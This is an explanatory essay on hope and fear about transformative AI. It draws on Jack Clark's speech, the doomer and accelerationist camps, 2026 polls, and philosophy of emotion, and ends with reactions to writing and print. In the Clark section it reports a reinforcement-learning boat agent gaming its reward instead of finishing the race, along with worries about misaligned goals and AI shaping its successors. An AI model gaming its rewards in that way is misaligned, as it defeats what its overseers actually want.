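# Whether to be hopeful or fearful about transformative AI

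## What are people asking when they ask whether to hope or fear?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as deeply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition depends on the AI's effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Discussions of superintelligence usually include existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived.

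On the standard account in philosophy, to hope for an outcome is to want it while believing it possible but not certain. To fear an outcome is to be averse to it while believing it possible but not certain. Optimists expect that things will probably go well, and pessimists expect that they will probably go badly. Since hope requires only a belief that the outcome is possible, a person can hope without being optimistic. The family of a sailor missing for ten days may believe that the sailor has probably drowned and still hope for a rescue. They feel both hope and fear about whether the sailor survived.

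People who ask whether to be hopeful or fearful about transformative AI usually want a stance, a lasting attitude that combines an expectation, a feeling and a readiness to act. The question is ambiguous because it can be about any of the three. People may be asking about the forecast (will it go well?), emotion (what is it right to feel?) or policy (should we press on or hold back?).

A cancer doctor might be optimistic about AI, putting the chance that it turns out well at four in five, and still be mostly afraid, because the remaining fifth includes disasters that nobody could undo. The same doctor might want development to go ahead at full speed, because patients are dying now of diseases that AI might help to cure. Someone might dispute the doctor's forecast, fear or preferred policy, but the three don't contradict one another. The forecast is about how likely the outcomes are. The fear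 is about how bad one of them would be, and whether it is justified is a question for the philosophy of emotion. The choice of policy depends on further facts, such as what would be lost through delay and whether slowing down would make anyone safer.

### An optimist who is deeply afraid

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a former technology journalist, said he was both optimistic and afraid in a speech at a Berkeley conference in October 2025. The speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), is a good test of how much a listener learns from the word "optimist".

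Clark uses "technology optimist" in an unusual sense. A technology optimist thinks that people can build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities), perhaps soon, while a technology pessimist thinks it is impossible. The optimism is mainly about how far and how fast the technology will go, so someone convinced that AGI will arrive next year and kill everybody would count as a technology optimist.

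Clark expects so much because of a decade spent watching new abilities appear as developers used more computing power. In 2012 a deep learning system won the ImageNet image-recognition contest using more data and computation than earlier entrants. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the best human player after an enormous amount of simulated practice. OpenAI, where Clark worked at the time, then built the first GPT language models. Clark reports coming to this view reluctantly and sees no technical obstacle ahead. Clark also points out that the leading companies are betting on the same prediction, with tens of billions of dollars going to AI training infrastructure in 2025 and hundreds of billions expected in 2026.

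Clark is also optimistic about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people actually want, but cautions that "success isn't certain". The evidence Clark offers is also much weaker than the ten-year record behind the optimism about rapid progress. It is mainly the number of people now paying attention to the problem, and Clark's belief that they will work on it together in earnest. This weakness is a problem for Clark's optimism because alignment is the part that bears on whether things go well.

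Clark gives more argument for the fear. He thinks that AI systems develop more complicated goals as they become more capable, and that they behave strangely when those goals don't quite fit people's preferences and the situation. His example is a program that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described in 2016. OpenAI had trained it to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The program kept steering the boat through one high-score barrel, hitting walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark sees no real difference between that boat and a language model trained on a reward that only roughly corresponds to being helpful.

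Clark's other reason is that AI systems had begun to help build their successors. They already sped up programmers at the AI companies and wrote sizeable pieces of the code used to train later systems. Clark did not call this self-improving AI, but expected more autonomy to come, and could not rule out that some later system would form views of its own about its design. Underneath both worries is the thought that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and so do not fully understand what they have made. (Clark says that none of this depends on whether the systems are really self-aware.)

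The boat example shows that a badly chosen reward can produce absurd behaviour. It doesn't show how often this happens in language models, how much harm results, or whether better training gets rid of it. Clark concedes that the point about successors is partly a guess about the future. But a fear takes less evidence to justify than a prediction, because the bad outcome only has to be really possible, and Clark claims no more than that.

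The optimism about progress and the fear also both come from Clark's expectation that AI will advance a long way. If Clark expected AI to stall at its 2025 level, remaining problems such as misaligned goals would be much less alarming.

A listener could not have guessed Clark's policy views from the words "technology optimist" alone. Clark proposed that the public force AI companies to disclose economic data for people worried about jobs, monitoring results for those worried about mental health and children, and details of misaligned systems for those worried about control. Clark also wanted the industry to spend less time persuading people and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders, but did not call for either a halt or more speed.

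### The camps in autumn 2026

Africanews, in a guide to the dispute from September 2026, divides the participants into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle.

The people called doomers have different backgrounds and make very different forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning of grave danger soon after ChatGPT's release, and the physicist Max Tegmark organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Africanews also counts Amodei as a doomer, though critics call it hypocritical to warn about the technology while selling it. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10%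 chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Someone who thinks the risk is that high may still think that humanity will probably survive.

Accelerationists believe that technological progress is inevitable and basically good for society, and they oppose regulation. The best known are the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, argues that safety rules would crush small companies that can't afford to comply. Members of this camp accuse the doomers of acting on behalf of companies that want regulation to keep out rivals. They stand to make fortunes from AI themselves, so their own motives are open to suspicion too, but neither side's motives show who is right. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is also in this camp, but because he thinks the warnings of existential danger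 are overblown.

Large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon are in the middle, talking about safety while working to keep regulation light. OpenAI is also in the middle, because it talks about AI's dangers but accelerates AI development anyway.

By autumn 2026, wanting to slow AI no longer marked a person as a doomer. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were worried about the feedback loop Clark had described, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that they were not asking for a pause, but wanted a way to slow down to exist before anyone needed it. On 12 September Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow down whenever safeguards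 could not keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* records that in 2023 Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down, when models were too weak to act as coherent agents or to deceive people in serious ways.

Other people reject the spectrum from doom to acceleration. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Some researchers regard AI as a normal technology that is important, but whose pace is limited by how quickly people and organisations change.

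### What the public and the experts say

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys from 2026 that asked about AI in different ways, and finds more negative than positive views in every one. When the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% said more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally both (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). In 2021, 37% said they were more concerned than excited.

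Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, which partly explains why only 9% chose the positive one in each survey. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm. The rise in negative views is harder to explain by the choice of answers. In the Gallup survey, conducted with Bentley University, nearly four in ten said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

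In September, Quinnipiac also asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That seems right, but the question asked only about what "could potentially" happen, and a person can be very concerned about a one-in-a-hundred chance. The answers are evidence of widespread fear, but they show almost nothing about what people expect to happen.

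Pew's 37% are the clearest case of people who report both feelings, but the figure is probably an undercount, since anyone who is hopeful but somewhat more worried is counted among the concerned. The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which only 17% expected AI's effect on the United States over ten years to be positive, while 42% expected it to be negative and 32% expected equal measures of both. Yet 57% expected a good effect on medical research, compared with 19% for the economy. People hope for cures and fear for their jobs, and they have to combine the two when they answer a single question about "AI".

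People's views on AI policy do not always match their hopes or fears about it. In the Annenberg survey, 43% of the people who expected a *very positive* impact said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on YouGov interviews with 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found more pessimism than optimism, but very few people wanted to stop AI. Most thought that the United States had to develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries, but the most common preference was to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll in October, 64% said that AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

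Opinion looks similar outside the United States. The pollster Public First surveyed over 2,000 people in each of six countries (Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France) on 13–15 September. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45% and 51% in each country thought AI was already advanced enough and wanted a pause, while 31% to 40% wanted work on more powerful models to continue. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the CBS result, since a person can want a pause on stronger models without wanting to stop AI. Both polls also took place within days of Amodei's essay, when the news was full of alarm.

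Experts are more hopeful than the public, though the size of the gap depends on who is surveyed. Pew found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compared AI practitioners with the public, found that only 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public viewed AI's long-term impact favourably. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 American adults with the 100 people *Time* magazine named as most influential in AI. The public worried about losing control of AI and saw few benefits, while the people on the *Time* list saw many benefits and talked more about regulation.

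The longest-running survey series on AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, which surveys people who publish at leading AI venues. In its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. So many of these researchers hold beliefs that leave room for both hope and fear, and may feel both.

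AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that 19,874 invitations produced 1,580 usable respondents. They put the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at a median of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%. Sharing a worry about extinction evidently does not produce agreement about policy. On the best pace for the next five years, 34% favoured going faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower.

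These figures may be unrepresentative and out of date. About one in ten of the people invited answered, researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, and the answers were over eighteen months old at publication, a long time in this field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also includes the criticism that asking for a probability of extinction itself promotes the idea. The wording could well raise the estimates, but it is less likely to explain why the median doubled between two surveys in the same series.

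A smaller and more recent survey is consistent with the 2023 results. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Yet 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Some respondents must have given both answers, since the two figures add up to more than 100%.

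Other alarming numbers concern disasters short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. With business as usual, they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The examples of catastrophe were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, they judged only five that likely. An expert could accept these estimates and still consider extinction very unlikely.

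### Four reasons for calling the question moot

Some people would not answer any of these surveys, because they think that nobody could find the answer or that it would make no difference. They give four reasons.

- Unpredictability: the long-run effects of AI are too uncertain for anyone to say whether they will be good or bad. This is an attack on the forecast.
- Inevitability: AI is coming whatever anybody thinks of it, so there is no point in debating whether to welcome it.
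- Human choice: the outcome is ours to decide, so asking how it will go treats a decision as if it were the weather.
- Only actions count: what matters is what people do about AI, and their feelings change nothing.

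## Can hope or fear be mistaken, and can both be right?

An older doubt underlies those four reasons, which is that feelings, like a taste for coffee, can't be right or wrong. If that were true of hope and fear, it would make no sense to ask whether AI warrants one or the other, no matter how well anyone could predict the future.

Suppose a man envies a rival's promotion, then learns that the rival was never promoted, but goes on feeling envious. He has made some kind of mistake. The philosopher James Fritz uses a case like this in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* (2021) to introduce fittingness. An emotion is fitting when it matches its object. Envy fits a rival's good fortune, grief fits the loss of someone valuable, and fear fits danger.

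An emotion can fail to fit its object in shape or in size, an idea Fritz takes from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson's paper *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000). Fear of an insect has the wrong shape if the insect is harmless. Terror at a wasp has the wrong size, because a wasp is only slightly dangerous.

The fallacy in D'Arms and Jacobson's title is concluding that an emotion doesn't fit because it is morally wrong to feel it. Yao calls the paper "now-canonical" and describes it as a warning to moral philosophers not to confuse an emotion's moral propriety with its accuracy. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Rational Sentimentalism*, a later book on the same theory, gives the example of a racist joke. There may be moral reasons not to be amused by the joke, but they don't show that it isn't funny.

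An emotion is prudent when it is good for the person who feels it, which is different from being fitting. Fritz points out that if an eccentric billionaire offers you a thousand dollars not to be amused by a very funny joke, amusement is imprudent but still fitting.

People confuse these standards when they argue about AI. A translator who has lost most of her clients may find it callous of her neighbour to be hopeful about AI. A therapist may tell a frightened patient that his fear is ruining his sleep. The translator and the therapist could both be right even if the neighbour's hope and the patient's fear are fitting. To show that the fear isn't fitting, the therapist would have to argue that AI is less dangerous than the patient thinks.

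Fritz judges whether a feeling is fitting by the evidence a person has. People who feared a nuclear war in October 1962 were not mistaken just because it didn't happen. Likewise, a good outcome from AI would not show that today's fears were unfitting, nor would a disaster show that today's hopes were.

### What it takes to hope

The standard account says that hoping for an outcome means wanting it and believing it possible but not certain. It sets no minimum probability. J. P. Day's 1969 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), requires only "some degree of probability, however small". So a person who thinks humanity has a 2% chance of surviving superintelligence can still hope that it will.

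Most philosophers who write about hope now think this account is missing something. Ariel Meirav, in *The nature of hope* (2009), argues that it counts cases of despair as hope. His best-known example, quoted in full in Milona's *Finding Hope*, is about a man who comes home delighted with a lottery ticket. His wife wants the money as much as he does, and they agree that the chance of winning is one in a hundred thousand. Yet he is full of hope and she is only amused. If hope were just a desire plus a belief that the outcome is possible, they would both have it.

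Meirav proposes that hope also involves an attitude toward whatever the outcome depends on, such as nature, fate, God or other people. A person hopes if they see this external factor as good, and despairs if they don't. For example, two programmers might want the same future from AI and both think it 60% likely. One believes that the companies and governments in charge basically mean well, while the other thinks they are indifferent to everyone else's interests. On Meirav's account, only the first hopes.

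That seems too strict. Milona objects that a person can hope that a thoroughly corrupt political system somehow produces a good result. Likewise, people who trust no AI company and no government can hope that competition, public pressure or luck will get humanity through. Milona would keep the two conditions, desire and the belief that the outcome is possible, but add that the belief must directly shape the desire. His example is a diner who wants a slice of pie and then hears that the restaurant often runs out. Her desire turns into hope, and she tries to catch the waiter's eye. A person in despair still has both the desire and the belief, but the belief no longer affects how they act, feel and pay attention.

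Jack Kwong once proposed a different extra condition, that the hoper must see a way for the outcome to come about and regard it as a genuine possibility. This would rule out a lot of hope about AI, since few people can describe any route to a safe superintelligence. But Kwong drops this condition in *Hope and Hopefulness* (2020). A shopper who picks up a new flavour of crisps can hope they taste good without seeing any way for that to happen. Kwong now distinguishes hoping, which is being aware of wanting something you think possible, from being hopeful, which is feeling good, on balance, about its chances. Seeing a way for it to happen is one of several things that can make a person hopeful.

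The distinction explains how Meirav's couple can both hope to win although only the husband is hopeful. It also applies to the prisoner on death row in *How to theorize about Hope* (Kwong, 2022), who hopes for a pardon but isn't hopeful, because pardons are extremely rare. Plenty of people who work on AI risk could likewise say that they hope somebody solves alignment but aren't hopeful about it. Clark is hopeful, and he sees people taking up the problem, which gives it a way to be solved.

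These repairs all add something about the person rather than a minimum probability, so two people with the same forecast for AI can differ in how hopeful they are without either having misread the evidence.

Low odds may still limit how *strong* a hope should be. Adrienne Martin describes two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who join a drug trial with less than a 1% chance of curing them. Alan dwells on how small the chance is, while Bess is sustained by the thought that she may be the one in a hundred. Rioux, in *Hope* (2021), reports that Michael Milona and Katie Stockdale think Bess's hope has the right shape, because a cure would be good and is possible, but is too big, because such odds are not encouraging. Rioux is unsure that this is a matter of fit. Perhaps a huge hope at tiny odds is wrong, if it is wrong at all, only because it leads people to plan badly. On either view, someone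 who gives a good future with AI a 1% chance can reasonably hope for it, but would need some further reason to build a life around that hope.

### Fritz's case that fear is nearly always fitting

Fritz writes about anxiety, by which he means worry about a particular bad outcome that may or may not happen, whether or not the worry is excessive. This is fear in the sense defined earlier. He argues as follows:

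1. For almost everyone, it is fitting to be anxious about an enormous range of possible outcomes.
2. Fit is demanding: when anxiety is fitting, a person who doesn't feel it falls short.
3. Feeling all of that anxiety would be bad for almost anyone.

So almost nobody can be as anxious as is fitting and as calm as is prudent.

The first premise rests on what Fritz calls the Simple View, that anxiety fits an outcome if the outcome would be bad and the person's evidence doesn't settle whether it will happen. To show how small the chance can be, Fritz imagines a Terrible Lottery. Someone has entered you against your will in a draw with 1,000 slips, one of which has your name on it. If that slip comes up, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Surely some anxiety is fitting even at those odds. Fritz thinks some would still be fitting with 99,999 blank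 slips, and invites anyone who doubts it to imagine a worse penalty.

Many bad outcomes are at least that likely, including cancer, war, losing one's job and, by most of the estimates researchers give, an AI catastrophe. But Fritz allows that some possibilities are so exotic that a person can rationally believe they won't happen, such as being murdered by Bigfoot tonight, and on some versions of the Simple View anxiety about those isn't fitting. People who think AI extinction is science fiction are in effect treating it as one of these possibilities. If they are right, fear of it isn't fitting, but they have to show much more than that extinction is unlikely.

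The second premise is harder to accept. Fit might permit anxiety without requiring it, just as a restaurant that allows smoking on its patio doesn't require anyone to smoke. A good reason to think so is that nobody could feel every fitting emotion, so a demand to feel them all would be impossible to meet. Fritz notes that Daniel Whiting uses this kind of argument about responses to art, and that Mark Nelson takes a similarly permissive view of belief.

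Fritz's reply begins with a case of anxiety that is too weak. Suppose I learn that there is a significant chance of a massive ecological disaster, and feel only the twinge I would feel if my niece looked likely to stub her toe. My anxiety is unfitting because it is far too weak. Feeling nothing at all would hardly be more fitting, so the absence of anxiety can be unfitting too.

This clever argument can be answered if emotions are something like claims about the world. The twinge is then a false claim that the disaster would be minor, whereas feeling nothing is more like keeping quiet. Someone who says that a bridge is slightly damaged when it is about to collapse has said something false, while someone who says nothing has not, though we may blame them for other reasons. Fritz says it is implausible to attach so much importance to the gap between a weak emotion and none, but on this view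 it is the gap between a false claim and no claim.

Fritz's best example against this is Dangerous Toy. You are trapped behind a transparent barrier, watching a child play with a toy that has a 5% chance of permanently blinding the child in one eye. You attend to nothing else, and you feel nothing. Most people would say that something has gone wrong, and the comparison with silence doesn't really explain what it is, since you can see the danger clearly. The problem may be a lack of fit, or it may be a lack of concern for the child, which is a moral failing. The example is convincing only about dangers that a person is attending to, and Fritz grants, for the sake of argument, that the demand to feel something goes no further.

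So the second premise is doubtful as a general rule, but more plausible for serious dangers that somebody has in mind. A person who fears an AI catastrophe when the evidence leaves it open is making no mistake, even if fitting emotions are only permitted. To criticise people who feel no fear, we need the stronger premise that fitting emotions are required. That premise would apply to an AI executive who says there is a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and feels nothing about it, but it is much less clear that it applies to a farmer who has never thought about the subject.

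The third premise is the easiest to accept. Anxiety is unpleasant, and it is useful mainly because it makes people careful. If I'm anxious that I left the stove on, I go back and check. But people are anxious about many things they can't affect. In another of Fritz's cases, a surgeon has just operated on someone you love, the operation is equally likely to have succeeded or failed, and you can't find out which for five minutes. Anxiety is fitting here even though it does no good.

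Fritz grants that it might be good for a person simply to respond to the truth, however unpleasant, but doubts that the benefit is large enough. If you have just read a book about historical atrocities and can take your mind off them without forgetting them, you'd usually be better off doing so, even though your sadness would end sooner than is fitting.

Anxiety can fit dangers that a person can't do anything about, as the surgery case and Dangerous Toy show. Limiting fitting anxiety to dangers a person can act on therefore doesn't close the gap. That limit would also make anxiety's usefulness part of what makes it fitting, which seems like the same mistake as counting the billionaire's money toward whether a joke is funny.

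The difference between fitting and prudent fear matters in practice for most people who worry about AI, since few of them have much influence over it. A nurse who thinks catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance could fittingly be more afraid than is good for her. A friend's suggestion that she stop reading about it before bed may be excellent advice, but it isn't evidence that there is nothing to fear. Fritz doesn't claim that fit should take priority when it conflicts with prudence, and mentions a view on which only practical standards have real authority over us.

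### Sixty, thirty, ten

Suppose a person has looked at the evidence and gives a 60% chance to a very good outcome from transformative AI, in which it cures most diseases and ends most poverty. She gives 30% to a mixed outcome, with large gains for some people and large losses for others, and 10% to a catastrophe such as human extinction.

She wants the very good outcome, is averse to the catastrophe, and thinks each is possible but not certain, so she meets the conditions for both hope and fear. Her hope is fitting because the outcome she wants really would be good and her evidence leaves it open. Her fear is fitting because the catastrophe really would be bad and is a hundred times more likely than losing the Terrible Lottery.

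Different numbers would change how strong each feeling should be. In a rough model, the fitting strength of a feeling is the probability of the outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Here, the very good outcome counts as 10 points of good, the catastrophe counts as 100 points of bad, and the mixed outcome is left out.

| Very good / mixed / catastrophe | Strength of hope | Strength of fear |
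|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% / 9% / 1% | 9 | 1 |
| 20% / 30% / 50% | 2 | 50 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | none | none |

Hope and fear both fit in the first three rows. In the last row the good outcome is certain, so she has nothing to fear, and she can look forward to the outcome but no longer hope for it.

The model is crude because the scores are invented and nobody has shown that fitting fear doubles when a probability doubles. If the catastrophe scored 20 instead of 100, the fear in the first row would drop from 10 to 2 and hope would be the stronger feeling. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore disagree about whether to be mainly hopeful or mainly afraid. More forecasting would not settle this, because they disagree about how bad extinction would be compared with how good a cure for cancer would be.

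Hope and fear are therefore both fitting on almost any forecast that a well-informed person might give. Philosophers have long thought that the two go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Seneca's comparison of hope and fear to a prisoner and the guard handcuffed to him, and Descartes held that hope always comes with anxiety. They had in mind a single uncertain event, such as a ship that may or may not come home. Having both is even easier with AI, because the hope and the fear can be about separate outcomes, rather than whether one event happens.

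Ordinary people seem to feel both hope and fear without difficulty. In the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots, and 70% agreed that they felt worried about the risks. At least 47% must have agreed with both. Chatbots are a much smaller matter than transformative AI, but the answers show that many people report both feelings when a survey asks about each separately instead of making them choose.

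Someone could accept all this and still want to know how to feel overall. Hume thought an uncertain event produces a mixture of joy and sorrow, which we call hope if the joy is stronger and fear if the sorrow is. Kwong's hopefulness is also a balance, but of feelings about the chances of a single outcome. An overall feeling about transformative AI would have to cover all its possible outcomes.

Overall hope or fear about transformative AI can be fitting or mistaken, because its arrival is a gamble that may be good or bad to face. Similarly, a patient who needs a risky operation can be glad on the whole to be having it, and her gladness is fitting if the operation is her best chance. It would be strange to tell her that she can only feel glad about surviving and afraid of dying, and can't have any feeling about the operation itself.

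But the balance leaves out a lot. Someone with strong hopes and equally strong fears may have a balance near zero, just like someone who feels nothing about AI, but only the first person is responding to what is at stake. The glad patient would likewise be missing something if her gladness stopped her from fearing the operation at all. So an overall feeling can be fitting, but it can't replace the hope and fear that go into it. Two reasonable people may also strike the balance differently because they weigh the outcomes differently.

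### Moods, money and borrowed opinions

People's hopes and fears about AI may often have causes other than evidence. In a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Geoffrey Hinton said that whether people expect superintelligence to be good or bad depends very much on whether they are optimists or pessimists. He described himself as mildly depressed and said this was why he was scared.

Money is another possible cause. In Pew's 2024 data, 73% of AI experts, but only 23% of American adults, expected AI to be good for jobs. The experts were people who had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing*, which discusses the finding, compares them to a salesman vouching for his own health tonic. Accelerationists likewise accuse doomers of having a financial motive for their fear.

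AI itself is a newer influence. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers found language models like GPT-4 to be much more optimistic than people about the creation of human-level AI. The researchers suggest that a constant, gentle push from such models could slowly change how the public sees AI. If so, some people's hopes will come from chatbots whose developers profit when people feel good about AI.

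However, language models also put the risk of an AI catastrophe well above zero. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023 disagreed far more, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.

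This doesn't contradict the finding Dolan describes. The questions were different, many of the models were much newer, and a 10% risk of extinction is compatible with expecting things to go well.

Kauk thinks the 10% is unlikely to be the models' independent judgment. More plausibly, it reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers aligned the models. References to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. If Kauk is right, someone who gets "about 10%" from each of five chatbots has little more evidence than someone who asks only one, like Wittgenstein's man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true.

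Still, none of these causes shows that a hope or a fear is mistaken. Whether fear of AI is fitting depends on how bad the possible outcomes are and how likely the evidence makes them, not on the frightened person's mood or finances. If a gloomy engineer is the only person worried about a bridge, the bridge may still be unsafe, and someone has to inspect it to find out.

A suspicious cause does affect how much anyone should learn from a feeling. If an investor would be hopeful about AI whatever the facts were, the investor's hope is no evidence that AI will go well. The investor also has a reason to recheck the arguments and see whether they would convince someone with nothing to gain. In his essay *Feeling Rational* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the popular idea that rationality is opposed to emotion, and argues that a feeling is irrational only if it rests on mistaken beliefs or on ways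 of thinking that tend to produce them. A more accurate picture of the world can strengthen a person's feelings as well as weaken them. On this view, an investor whose hope rests on wishful thinking has something to correct, even if the hope happens to match the facts. But a critic has to show that the hope does rest on wishful thinking, and the fact that the investor owns shares in an AI company is not enough.

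Mood is a harder case than money, because gloom can be a result of fearing AI as well as a cause of it. NDTV's *'They Don't Have Principles'* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that it makes him "very sad" to have spent his life developing something that is now extremely dangerous. That sadness comes from a belief about AI. If people who fear AI are gloomier than people who don't, their beliefs about AI may be part of the reason.

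Mood may also affect which of two fitting feelings a person notices. Alan and Bess agree about the odds of a cure but differ in whether they dwell on the 1% or the 99%. Similarly, two researchers could both accept the 60/30/10 forecast, with the cheerful one thinking mostly about the cures and the gloomy one mostly about the catastrophe. Neither the hope nor the fear would be a mistake, but the cheerful researcher would go wrong by no longer taking the 10% seriously, as would the gloomy one by forgetting about the 60%.

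## What did people expect of writing and printing, and what followed?

To decide whether to be hopeful or fearful about AI, many people look for evidence in earlier technologies for storing and spreading ideas. Writing and printing are old enough that we can compare what people said about them with what happened.

### Plato's case against writing

The best-known attack on writing is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from about 370 BC (available in translation from Perseus, an online classics library). Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth shows his inventions to King Thamus. Theuth promises that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories, but Thamus expects the opposite.

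Thamus first argues that being able to create an art is different from being able to judge whether it helps or harms people, and that Theuth, who invented letters, is too fond of them to judge them well. He then predicts that people will rely on written marks, stop practising their memories and become forgetful. They will read a lot without a teacher, so they will seem to know many things while being mostly ignorant, and they will be hard to get along with. Socrates adds that written words seem intelligent, but a reader who questions them only gets the same words again. He also objects that a text reaches people whether or not they can understand it, and that its author isn't there to defend it.

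Socrates accepts that a wise person may write for amusement or to store up reminders for old age, but he thinks serious teaching takes live conversation.

Greeks had used their alphabet for nearly four centuries by then, and Egyptians had been writing for far longer, so this wasn't a reaction to something new. Phaedrus also accuses Socrates of making the story up, and Plato put the dialogue in writing. So it's better to read the story as an argument about what writing does to people than as a record of what anyone feared when writing was invented.

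Thamus was probably right about memory. People who keep phone numbers in their phones know few of them by heart, and some educated Greeks memorised far more than hardly anyone attempts now. In Xenophon's *Symposium*, a guest called Niceratus says that his father made him learn all of Homer, and that he can still recite the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*, nearly 28,000 lines in total. Another guest, Antisthenes, replies that the professional reciters know the same poems, and asks whether Niceratus has ever met a stupider group of people. If someone can remember all of Homer and still be a fool, losing that ability may not make people much less wise.

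The worry about false wisdom is more serious, since many people do think they understand a subject when they have only read about it. But Thamus compares readers with pupils who have a good teacher. Most people have no such teacher for most subjects, and without reading they would know nothing about them.

Socrates was also wrong to treat a text's inability to answer questions as purely a defect. Other people can reply to a written argument in writing, as Aristotle did to his teacher Plato, and as commentators have done to both ever since. It's also easier to catch a mistake in a text that stays the same than in a speaker who changes position when challenged.

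Nobody in the dialogue mentions what writing would do for kings. The earliest tablets from Mesopotamia mostly record rations, livestock and labour. In *Tristes Tropiques* (1955), the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss suggested that the main function of early writing was to make it easier to enslave people. That's probably too strong, but a ruler can tax or conscript a large population much more easily with a list of names.

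### What people hoped and feared from print

Johannes Gutenberg set up Europe's first press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, though people in East Asia had been printing for centuries. The Catholic Church was one of the biggest early customers. According to *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012), the Church had printers produce ordinances, works of popular piety, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, which were certificates that promised to reduce the punishment for sins.

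Martin Luther began his revolt against the Church in 1517 by attacking the sale of indulgences. He called the press "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace", because it would carry the Gospel forward. The popes he attacked also hoped that print would spread the truth, though they disagreed with him about what was true.

People who copied books by hand had more to fear. In the 1470s Filippo de Strata, a friar and scribe in Venice who called the pen a virgin and the press a whore, begged the doge to get rid of the printers. He said they were starving honest scribes and corrupting the young with cheap erotic poetry.

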